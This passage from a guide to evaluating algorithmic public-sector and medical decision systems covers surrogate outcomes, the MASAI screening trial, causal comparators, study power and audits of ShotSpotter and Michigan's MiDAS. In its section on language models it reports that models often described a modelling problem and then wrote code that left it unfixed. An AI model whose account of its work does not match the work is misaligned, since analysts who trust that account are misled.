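Screening must meet a higher standard because it exposes healthy people to harm. The UK National Screening Committee looks for a reduction in cancer deaths before it recommends a programme, according to its *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025). Trials that can show such a reduction need many thousands of participants and take 5 to 15 years, so developers of screening software have a strong reason to offer results on an earlier measure instead.

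### Older computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of breast-screening software, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. It could mark many cancers that radiologists had overlooked on old films. On that early promise, American clinics widely adopted it after regulators approved it in 1998.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study. At those seven, the share of women without breast cancer who got a negative result fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by about 20 per cent. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

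Those were early versions, and some of the users were beginners. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined more than 600,000 later mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD. Those who had worked both ways caught a smaller share of cancers at screening (lower sensitivity) when they used the software. Perhaps some of them looked less carefully when it marked nothing.

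Neither study randomised anyone, so differences between clinics or patients could have affected the results. Still, CAD's ability to mark cancers on old films was a poor surrogate for what radiologists found when they used it, let alone for deaths.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides much better evidence about a newer system. The trial randomised 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software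 also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

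| Measure | With AI | Standard | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Radiologists found more cancer |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | False alarms hardly changed |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | The work fell by 44% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | AI support is unlikely to be much worse |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Screening caught a larger share of diagnosed cancers |

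The detection rate is the most quoted screening result, but it is one of the weakest surrogates. Webb and colleagues advise against counting early-stage cancers as an endpoint, because screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). A woman who has surgery for such a tumour is worse off. In two trials, X-ray screening for lung cancer found more cancers but did not reduce deaths.

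The AI group's radiologists found 76 extra cancers, of which 53 were invasive. Most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes this as a sign of real benefit. The ten extra triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, support that view, as does the absence of any rise in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly, so overdiagnosis could account for some of them.

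Interval cancers are a better surrogate because they include cancers that screening missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the result narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore goes too far in reporting that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 per cent. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority.

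Counting cancers found at screening and those found afterwards, the AI group had 420 and the control group 355. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. If screening had not found them, the other 65 would either have appeared after the follow-up ended or never have appeared at all, and two years of data are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

By the same calculation, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4 per cent if AI support had found the 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers. About two-thirds of the reported gain in sensitivity would therefore have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

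### What remains unknown about deaths

MASAI has not reported deaths from breast cancer. The closest available surrogate is the number of advanced cancers, which Webb and colleagues prefer because overdiagnosis does not inflate it in the same way. Across screening and the interval afterwards, 82 women in the AI group had a tumour larger than 2 cm, compared with 96 in the control group. The ratio is about 0.85, but a rough confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.14. The direction is encouraging, and the AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers, 43 compared with 59.

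It would be hard to settle the matter by counting deaths. In their simulations, Sasieni and colleagues assume that 40 per cent of advanced breast cancers and 10 per cent of early ones are fatal, which is probably too high for modern treatment. At those rates, catching 14 tumours before they grew large would save roughly four lives among some 53,000 women, a difference too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance.

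Someone could reasonably argue that the MASAI trial does not need evidence on deaths, because earlier trials have already shown that mammography reduces them and MASAI changed only how radiologists read the images. Webb and colleagues treat an updated version of a proven test differently from a new one. Health services replaced an older stool test for bowel cancer with a better one without waiting for evidence on deaths, and few people object.

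That argument is persuasive for a clinic that aims to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers. The reduced workload is an outcome in its own right, and the interval cancer rate is fair evidence of safety, at least in a Swedish programme using this software. The argument does not support a claim that AI reading saves lives. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using it, so cancer registries may eventually show whether it does, if somebody records which women had their mammograms read with AI.

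### Reporting a surrogate that nobody has validated

If the surrogate has not been validated, the reviewer should report it under its own name, state the level of evidence linking it to the final outcome, and give a date for measuring that outcome. The reviewer should convert the surrogate into a number of deaths or evictions only as a labelled illustration.

In the invented city, the entry might read: "We compared rent arrears three months after a wrongful suspension with arrears among similar claimants whose payments continued. Arrears often precede eviction, but no trial has shown that a change in arrears leads to a matching change in evictions. We will count evictions at 18 months." The reviewer should add any way the system could affect evictions without affecting early arrears, such as a loan or a landlord who agrees to wait.

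Some surrogates also matter in themselves. Webb and colleagues note that treatment for advanced cancer is often harsher and more expensive, so avoiding it can be worthwhile even if the patient would have survived. Arrears also frighten people and damage their credit, so the reviewer can count them as a harm without claiming anything about evictions. A fall in arrears is therefore an improvement, but the city still has to count evictions to know whether they fell too.

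## Estimate what the system changed

The reviewer in the invented city can count the households evicted after a suspension, but that count doesn't show how many would have been evicted anyway. A system's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a comparator, meaning whatever the organisation would have done without the system.

### Name the comparator

In the invented city, the system can appear harmful or beneficial depending on what it is compared with. This table assumes that caseworkers would keep their 20 per cent hit rate however many claims they investigated, and that the city would always suspend payments to one in five of the people it clears.

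| Invented alternative to the present system | Overpayments found | Wrongful suspensions | Present system's wrongful suspensions, compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers pick 400 claims | 80 | 64 | 76 more |
| Caseworkers pick 1,000 claims | 200 | 160 | 20 fewer |
| Staff investigate the 400 highest scores | 120 | 56 | 84 more |

The fraud unit will probably prefer the comparison with 1,000 caseworker investigations, and an advice charity the one with 400. The right comparison depends on what the city would do without the score. If the council has already committed money for 1,000 investigations a year, using the score prevents 20 wrongful suspensions. If the council paid for the extra 600 only because it expected more hits with the score, using the score causes 76 more wrongful suspensions. Budget papers may show which is the case, and the reviewer should write down the chosen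 comparison before looking at any results.

Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is usually to sort people by hand using rules and priority categories. Those rules have faults too, so a reviewer who uses perfect decisions as the standard will condemn almost any system, with or without a model.

### Why an accurate prediction may not help anyone

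Write X for what an agency knows about a person and Y for the outcome, such as eviction. Y(1) is the outcome if the agency acts and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Three averages are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E[Y \| X] | What happened to people like this, under whatever the agency did |
| E[Y(0) \| X] | What would happen to them if the agency did nothing |
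| E[Y(1) − Y(0) \| X] | What the agency's action changes for them |

Liu and colleagues find that most systems predict E[Y | X], the expected outcome for people with given characteristics. An agency that wants to prevent evictions also needs to know how its action changes that outcome. Suppose the invented city can send a debt adviser to 100 households. Among 100 households with heavy debts, 60 would be evicted without an adviser and 58 with one. Among 100 households that have missed a single payment, 30 would be evicted without an adviser and 15 with one. If the city used a perfectly accurate risk model to choose the households at highest risk, it would send the adviser to the heavily indebted group and prevent 2 evictions instead of 15.

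The city might still choose to help the people in most danger first, which here would mean losing 13 homes. Liu and colleagues accept that aim as legitimate but want agencies to state it openly.

Results also depend on what staff do with the output. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations about which job programme would help each unemployed person most, so even perfect estimates of the programmes' effects would have changed little.

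### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation observes only for people who received a particular decision. A court never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Liu and colleagues cite lending research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

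The invented city's hit rate has the same flaw. To learn about the claims that staff leave alone, the city could investigate 100 claims drawn at random in place of the 100 lowest-scoring of the 1,000 it investigates now. If the random claims had a 5 per cent hit rate, the city would find at most about 25 fewer overpayments a year. The drop would probably be smaller, because the claims it gave up had the lowest scores. Staff should not suspend payments during the random checks, because they have no reason to suspect these claimants.

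### Successful interventions make a model look wrong

A different problem arises when the organisation records everyone's outcome but has already changed some of them. For a decision D, equal to 1 if the agency acts and 0 if it does not, the recorded average is:

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] + P(D = 1 | X) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, D = 1]

The last term is the share of people the agency acted on, multiplied by the effect on them. If the action prevents harm, this term is negative, and the recorded risk is lower than the risk without intervention, which the model was meant to predict. The gap grows as the agency helps more people.

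In this invented hospital, an alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and doctors treat all of them.

| Invented figures | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Apparent share of alerts that are correct | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent share of deteriorating patients flagged | 69% | 36% |

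The alert saved 30 patients from deteriorating, but it would appear to have broken in a routine accuracy check. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) produced this effect with a published hospital model by simulating doctors treating more of the flagged patients and preventing some of the predicted harm. Measured accuracy fell sharply, although the model's predictions had not changed. A hospital that relied on the measured accuracy alone might retrain or abandon a tool that was working.

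Decisions can also make predictions come true. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of lending in which each decision affects the applicant's later ability to repay. A lender that judges itself by accuracy can appear to improve because applicants' finances have worsened, so more of its refusals count as correct.

### Whether language models predict the right quantity

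Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, so a model may have chosen between E[Y | X] and E[Y(0) | X] in the system under review. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on three tasks: screening child-welfare reports, choosing patients for extra care and choosing jobseekers for training. In each task, the right target was the expected outcome without the intervention.

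The simplest correct approach is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention, since under two assumptions:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

One assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, past decisions were unrelated to how each person would have fared without help. This assumption fails if a caseworker acted on something missing from the file, such as a child's bruises. The other assumption is that every type of person had some chance of receiving no help.

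When the request gave no hint of the problem, the five newest models wrote correct code in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses, 2 per cent of healthcare responses and 78 per cent of employment responses. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on employment because the employment data are well known in research on causal effects. Once the request explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and what the predictions were for, the newest models wrote correct code at least 99 per cent of the time.

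The models' explanations were a poor guide to their code. In 57 per cent of the child-welfare responses without a hint, the newest models described the problem and then wrote code that did not fix it. Many of those responses said the problem remained, but a busy analyst might not read that far. A reviewer should therefore check which people the code selects for training. Even correct code may predict the wrong label. The healthcare task predicted cost, the proxy that, in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, made Black patients look healthier than they were.

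### Randomised hold-outs

The most reliable way to estimate an effect is to withhold the system from a group chosen at random. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. The reviewer must decide what to randomise. If the invented city left some high-scoring claims uninvestigated at random, it could estimate how an investigation affects a household. To estimate the effect of the score, it would have to give the score to randomly chosen offices and let the others choose claims by judgement, with the same number of investigations in each office.

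A hold-out gives a valid estimate only if one group's treatment does not affect the other. This condition fails if caseworkers who see the score tell colleagues which kinds of cases it flags, or if extra investigations in one office delay new claims in another. Trials also go wrong when staff get around the assignment, or when researchers lose track of more people in one group than the other.

In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a trial of an early warning system for students at risk of dropping out, with about 38,000 students in 73 schools. It randomly assigned about half of the schools to use the system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had struggled to put the system into practice, so the results are better evidence of what ordinary schools achieved with it than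 of what it could do in ideal conditions. One year was also too short to measure graduation.

### Monitoring a medical tool without withholding it

Ansari and colleagues object to withholding a tool's output for randomly chosen patients once doctors have built it into their work. The tool is then part of standard care, and patients without it may receive worse treatment or fewer resources.

This objection is persuasive when good evidence shows that the tool helps. It is weaker at launch, when nobody knows whether the tool helps and a hospital that cannot equip every ward at once has to leave some out anyway. Its strength also depends on what the system does to people. In a benefits office, withholding the score might spare claimants in the hold-out group a wrongful suspension, and the main cost would be overpayments that the city fails to recover.

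Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the accuracy figures instead. The hospital first estimates how much the treatment changes the risk of the people who receive it, then compares treatment before and after the launch:

Effect of tool = (effect of treatment × share treated)after − (effect of treatment × share treated)before

Suppose doctors in the invented hospital treated 2 per cent of patients before the alert and 12 per cent afterwards, and treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 30 percentage points. The alert's effect is (−0.30 × 0.12) − (−0.30 × 0.02) = −0.03, or 30 fewer deteriorations per 1,000 patients. The corrected share of alerts that are right is the observed share minus this effect divided by the share of patients flagged:

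0.10 − (−0.03 / 0.10) = 0.40

This recovers the true 40 per cent without hiding an alert from anyone. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the truth even when a new blood test also increased treatment. The uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65 per cent when treatment had risen by 16 percentage points.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated treatment effect. If treatment actually lowered risk by 10 points, the true share of correct alerts would be 20 per cent, but a hospital that assumed 30 points would report 40 per cent. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influenced both treatment and recovery, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, tools that make one prediction per patient, and tools that influence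 doctors only through alerts. It is reasonable to use if the hospital already has a trial of the treatment, but risky if the treatment's benefit is in doubt.

### Staggered roll-outs

An agency that plans to give every office the system can still introduce it one office at a time and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. Choosing the order at random makes this a proper experiment.

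Suppose the invented city had introduced the score in its northern office first. Wrongful suspensions there rose from 32 to 70 a year, while in the southern office, still without the score, they rose from 32 to 40. The estimated effect is (70 − 32) − (40 − 32), or 30 extra suspensions a year. Without a random order, this calculation assumes that suspensions in the north would also have risen by 8 without the score. That assumption fails if managers chose the north because its caseload was already growing, and it can also fail if the southern staff heard about the score and changed how they worked.

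When the south starts using the score, the analyst should compare each new office only with offices that have not started. If the north is used as the comparison group while the score's effect there is still growing, the effect in the south will look too small.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many systems treat people differently depending on whether their score is above or below a cut-off. Two students whose scores differ by a thousandth are probably alike in other respects, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off is likely to come from the different treatment. Estimating the treatment's effect from this jump is called a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the score, that nobody can manipulate a score to move it across the cut-off, and that no other programme uses the same cut-off.

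Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* to evaluate Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state launched in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8 to predict the chance of graduating from high school on time, and labels the student as low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to attend to high-risk students first but lets the schools decide how to help. About two-thirds of districts log in at least once a year.

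The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Across about 215,000 students, nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and under 70 per cent at high risk. The system underestimated almost all students' chances of graduating, especially those of White students. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80 per cent, White students had predicted chances of around 35 per cent and non-White students around 60 per cent. A school that helped students in order of predicted risk would therefore help White students before non-White students who were equally likely to graduate.

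The system adds a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, to each student's predicted chance of graduating and also subtracts it from that prediction. A student is labeled high risk if the upper figure is below 0.785, low risk if the lower figure is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues compared students within 0.01 of each boundary between labels, in districts that used the system.

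| Change of label | Students compared | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates are positive, but both confidence intervals include zero. Liu and colleagues summarise the study as suggesting weak or null effects, which is too pessimistic. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an effect would have to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a 4.8-point gain, the study would have needed about four times as many students near the boundary.

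The design also cannot show what the whole system achieved. It measures the label's effect on students near the boundary, and those at greatest risk are far below it. If counsellors have fixed hours, some of the gap may come from their spending less time with students just above the boundary. In an extreme case, a gain of 2.4 points below the boundary and a loss of 2.4 above it would produce the same 4.8-point gap with no overall improvement.

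Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual predictions. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. The 11 per cent of students it ranked as most at risk had a graduation rate of 68 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the group picked by the model that also used individual data. If help raises the chance of graduating by the same amount for every student who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the simpler approach was also "much more actionable", since a state can give a struggling school more money or reduce its class sizes.

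The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption about help. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that a label's effect differed for non-White students or for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. But they checked only students near the boundaries, and there were so few of these that the checks could have missed a sizeable difference. Targeting schools also misses struggling students at good schools. About 10 per cent of students were not on the school-based list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying the result to less segregated places or to cities such as New York.

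### Interrupted time series

When everyone gets a system on the same day, the reviewer can project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened. This method is called an interrupted time series. It needs many measurements before the launch, and it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the system. It often fails because the organisation changed something else at the same time, began recording the outcome differently, or launched the system in response to an unusually bad year that would have been followed by a better one anyway.

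Kentucky is a good place to test how long an effect lasts. From 8 June 2011, a state law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. According to Liu and colleagues, the law also required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. The law substantially changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Many of the people who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money. Both changes eroded over time as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial both increased.

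The New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues projected large gains if judges followed the algorithm. In Kentucky, a score and a legal default did not produce those gains with real judges, although this does not show that the predictions were inaccurate. A review that ended after six months would have overstated the lasting change.

Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different trends across regions. Liu and colleagues describe another analysis of the same law, with data from 2009 to 2013, that found a gap in the type of bail. The move to release without payment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants at the same risk level, by 30 per cent at low risk and 62 per cent at moderate risk. Both findings can be true because a defendant who has to pay may still get out of jail. A reviewer who counted only detention would miss the cost of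 that payment.

The law covered the whole state at once, so Kentucky had no unaffected courts to use as a comparison. The law also changed both the default decision and the use of the score, and the figures cannot separate their effects. Anyone repeating such a study should count missed court dates per defendant charged as well as per defendant released. A reform that releases more people changes the mix of defendants released, so the rate per defendant released can rise even if no individual becomes more likely to miss court.

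### How many people a study needs

Small studies often miss real effects. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two equal groups with event rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from 80 per cent power. To detect a fall in evictions from 10 to 9 per cent:

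n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

The study would need about 27,000 people in total. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed. A fall from 10 to 9.5 per cent would take about 55,000 people per group, while a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would take only about 430.

Randomising whole offices or schools requires more people still, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each place and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The trial in 73 schools had about 520 students in each. With an illustrative ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 11, so 38,000 students would provide about as much information as 3,300 randomised individually.

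### What a small agency can do

The invented city investigates 1,000 claims a year. If it randomly assigned them to two procedures, it could reliably detect a fall in wrongful suspensions from 14 per cent of investigations to about 8 per cent, but not a fall to 12 per cent. An agency this size has several better options than a study that will almost certainly be inconclusive.

The city can agree on one protocol with other cities that use the same score and pool the results. It can also measure an outcome that varies for every claimant, such as waiting time, instead of eviction, which happens to only a few. If waiting times for new claims have a standard deviation of 15 days, detecting a three-day increase takes about 390 claims per group.

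A cheaper first step is to find out whether the score changes decisions. Before seeing the scores, caseworkers can record which claims they would investigate, and the city can count how often they change their minds afterward. If they rarely do, the score can't have much effect through their choice of claims, and a long study of evictions would waste money. If they often do, the city can follow the people whose claims were decided differently.

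Staff can also trace individual cases. With 140 wrongful suspensions a year, one person could phone every household, ask what happened to the rent and check the answer against landlords' letters. This can show whether suspensions lead to arrears and then eviction, as suspected, but not how many evictions the city would have had without the score. Even if none of the 140 households lost its home, the true eviction rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, because the upper 95 per cent confidence limit after zero events in n cases is roughly 3/n.

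The agency should always report the range of effects that its data allow. "We found no significant increase in evictions" could describe a study that ruled out all but a tiny increase, or one too imprecise to detect a doubling. Before collecting data, the city should decide how large an increase would be unacceptable. Once it has the results, it should report whether the confidence interval excludes an increase that large. If the interval does not, the city still does not know whether the score is safe. In the meantime, it can limit the possible damage by continuing to pay people until an investigation is complete.

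## Obtain the data and the authority: lessons from public-sector audits

A reviewer who has chosen good outcomes and a sensible comparator may still be unable to start, because other people hold the records. In the invented city, the fraud unit, landlords, the housing department and the court each hold some of the records, and nobody has combined them.

### What an auditor needs

The auditor needs a decision log that shows, for every claim the model scored, the score it gave at the time, the model version, what staff did and when. Some databases overwrite old scores each time the model runs, so the auditor should ask the city to preserve the log before doing anything else.

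The auditor also needs people's later records from other agencies, and matching them is rarely perfect. Suppose the reviewer can trace only 126 of the 140 wrongly suspended households, and 9 of those 126 lost their home. The total among all 140 could then be anywhere from 9 to 23. The 14 untraced households may well include the worst affected, since people who have lost their home are hard to trace.

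Linking records from different agencies takes legal authority, because people gave their details to each agency for a different purpose. Depending on the country, that authority might come from a statute, a data-sharing agreement or the claimants' consent. A statistics office can sometimes match the files and return them without names. If a private supplier runs the model, the contract may determine what the auditor can see, so a public body should secure the right to logs and test results before it buys.

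The auditor needs freedom to publish. The operator should be able to correct factual errors and protect personal data, but not to delay the report indefinitely or approve its conclusions. Both sides should agree to this in writing before anyone knows the results.

### Who can get the records

| Reviewer | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Can open almost any file | Managers choose the question and control publication |
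| Contracted auditors | Whatever the contract allows | The client pays and usually sets the scope |
| Public audit offices | Legal powers over public bodies, often weaker over suppliers | Choose their own topics and publish, but can rarely force a change |
| Courts | Can order disclosure | Strong, but limited to the claims and people before them |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Public records, or data that a partner shares | Free to choose the question, unless the partner sets conditions |

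No single reviewer has both the best access and the most independence. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's cooperation to study the cost-based score. Internal reviewers could have done the same analysis years earlier if anyone had asked them to.

### Gunshot alerts in New York City

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. When its sensors pick up a suspected shot, employees of the company, now called SoundThinking, check the recording and alert the New York Police Department (NYPD) if they think the sound was gunfire. The NYPD had paid $45.4 million for the service by June 2023.

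Their contract judges the system by this formula:

Performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The target is 90 per cent. In February 2022, the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105/135, or 78 per cent. False alarms raise the score because they count as published alerts. The company could have reached 90 per cent that month (270/300) by publishing 165 more false alarms, each sending officers to a place where nobody had fired a gun. Nothing suggests that it published false alarms deliberately.

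In June 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* used a measure that the contract omits: whether officers found evidence of a shooting when they arrived. The comptroller is an elected official who can audit city departments under the city charter. The auditors chose the measure over the objections of the police and took it from the police department's own tracking report.

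In June 2023, officers answered 940 alerts. They confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13 per cent), judged 47 (5 per cent) unfounded, and could not tell whether there had been a shooting in the other 771. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm. In the other months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts.

SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* rightly objects that a shooter may leave and take the shell casings, so an unconfirmed alert can still be real. The share of June alerts that were gunfire could have been anywhere from 13 per cent, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95 per cent, if every one was real. Brad Lander, then comptroller, went beyond what his auditors had found when he later complained of "false positives" that sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of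 the time".

The company prefers to cite a review by the analytics firm Edgeworth, which put accuracy above 97 per cent but has the opposite weakness. The calculation relied on police customers reporting errors to the company, so a false alarm that nobody reported counted as a success. The police could narrow the range by checking unconfirmed alerts against later witness statements, ballistic evidence and hospital records. They told the auditors that some alerts are probably confirmed later, but they do not record which ones.

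The auditors also examined response times. According to public figures, police reached ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than 911 calls, but the calls included all critical incidents, such as burglaries. The advantage over calls about shots fired outdoors was 1 minute 38 seconds. Police replied that witnesses may hesitate before calling, and nobody can measure for how long. In the auditors' data, ShotSpotter took an average of 43 seconds to send an alert, so its lead over a witness who called immediately would be roughly 55 seconds. For the lead to reach five minutes, the average witness would have to wait just over four minutes before calling.

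One finding in the system's favour is that nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. An evaluation should count those cases and ideally find out whether any victims survived because officers came. SoundThinking argued that the audit should have measured lives saved, which neither the audit nor the contract does.

The police accepted two of the five recommendations, agreeing to pay invoices on time and to follow up on areas where the system missed its target. They rejected the most important one, to evaluate the system more thoroughly before renewing the contract, saying this was not feasible in the time left. In February 2025, the comptroller refused to register the renewal, but only because of procedural faults such as an extra one-year option. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that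 the law does not let the office refuse a contract over the product's poor performance.

Two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The renewal kept the 90 per cent standard, and the company reported an average of 94 per cent for 2024. Other cities also continue to buy the system. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) notes that there is little data to show the technology works.

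### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. In many cases the computer made the decision alone and imposed a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The system succeeded by its own measures. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports about 27,000 fraud findings in a year, five times the usual number, and $57 million collected.

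The first independent measure came from appeals. In February 2016, the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that claimants challenged. According to the Associated Press (2017), 64 per cent were dismissed and 22 per cent went back to the agency. But appeals are a case of selective labels. Claimants had 30 days to object, and Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016) reports that many never received a notice. Appeals resolved only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings from the period, and the people who appealed may have had the strongest cases.

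The remaining cases had to be reopened to learn about them. WDET's *Levin* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for this, and that the US Labor Department told the state to re-examine about 60,000 cases. The governor's office replied that state law did not allow it to review cases more than a year old. Levin said federal officials disagreed, because the state had not followed federal rules in the first place.

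The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed its own decisions, asking whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had intended fraud. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
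| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure, 93 per cent, comes from the first 22,427 computer-only cases reviewed. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) still gives it as the system's error rate. Errors were less common in the cases reviewed later, so the lower figure is the better estimate, though it is still terrible. The second row suggests that adding a member of staff may not make a system safe, although the cases sent to investigators may have differed from the others.

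Many errors arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over every week. For example, a claimant who earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven would average $600 a week over the 13 weeks, and so would appear to have worked throughout and hidden it. In an interim count limited to cases in which staff had been involved, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72 per cent of reversals to this practice. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records the Detroit Free Press obtained under freedom of information law pointed to another fault, in importing data.

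In its final statement, the agency gave a milder account, saying that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. This may be right, since the interim count covered fewer than 7,000 of the roughly 44,000 reversals. But averaged wages are poor evidence of overpayment, just as they are of fraud, and the agency was classifying its own errors. An outside auditor should have re-read a random sample of the cases.

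The agency had told the Auditor General that it agreed with most of the audit's findings and was already acting on them. It had stopped computer-only fraud decisions in August 2015, before the audit appeared, so that change cannot be credited to the audit. A lawyer for claimants doubted that much had changed, because staff at hearings could not explain why they had signed off on a fraud finding. Afterwards, the state replaced the agency's director, wrote the ban on computer-only fraud findings into law and began refunding $20.8 million.

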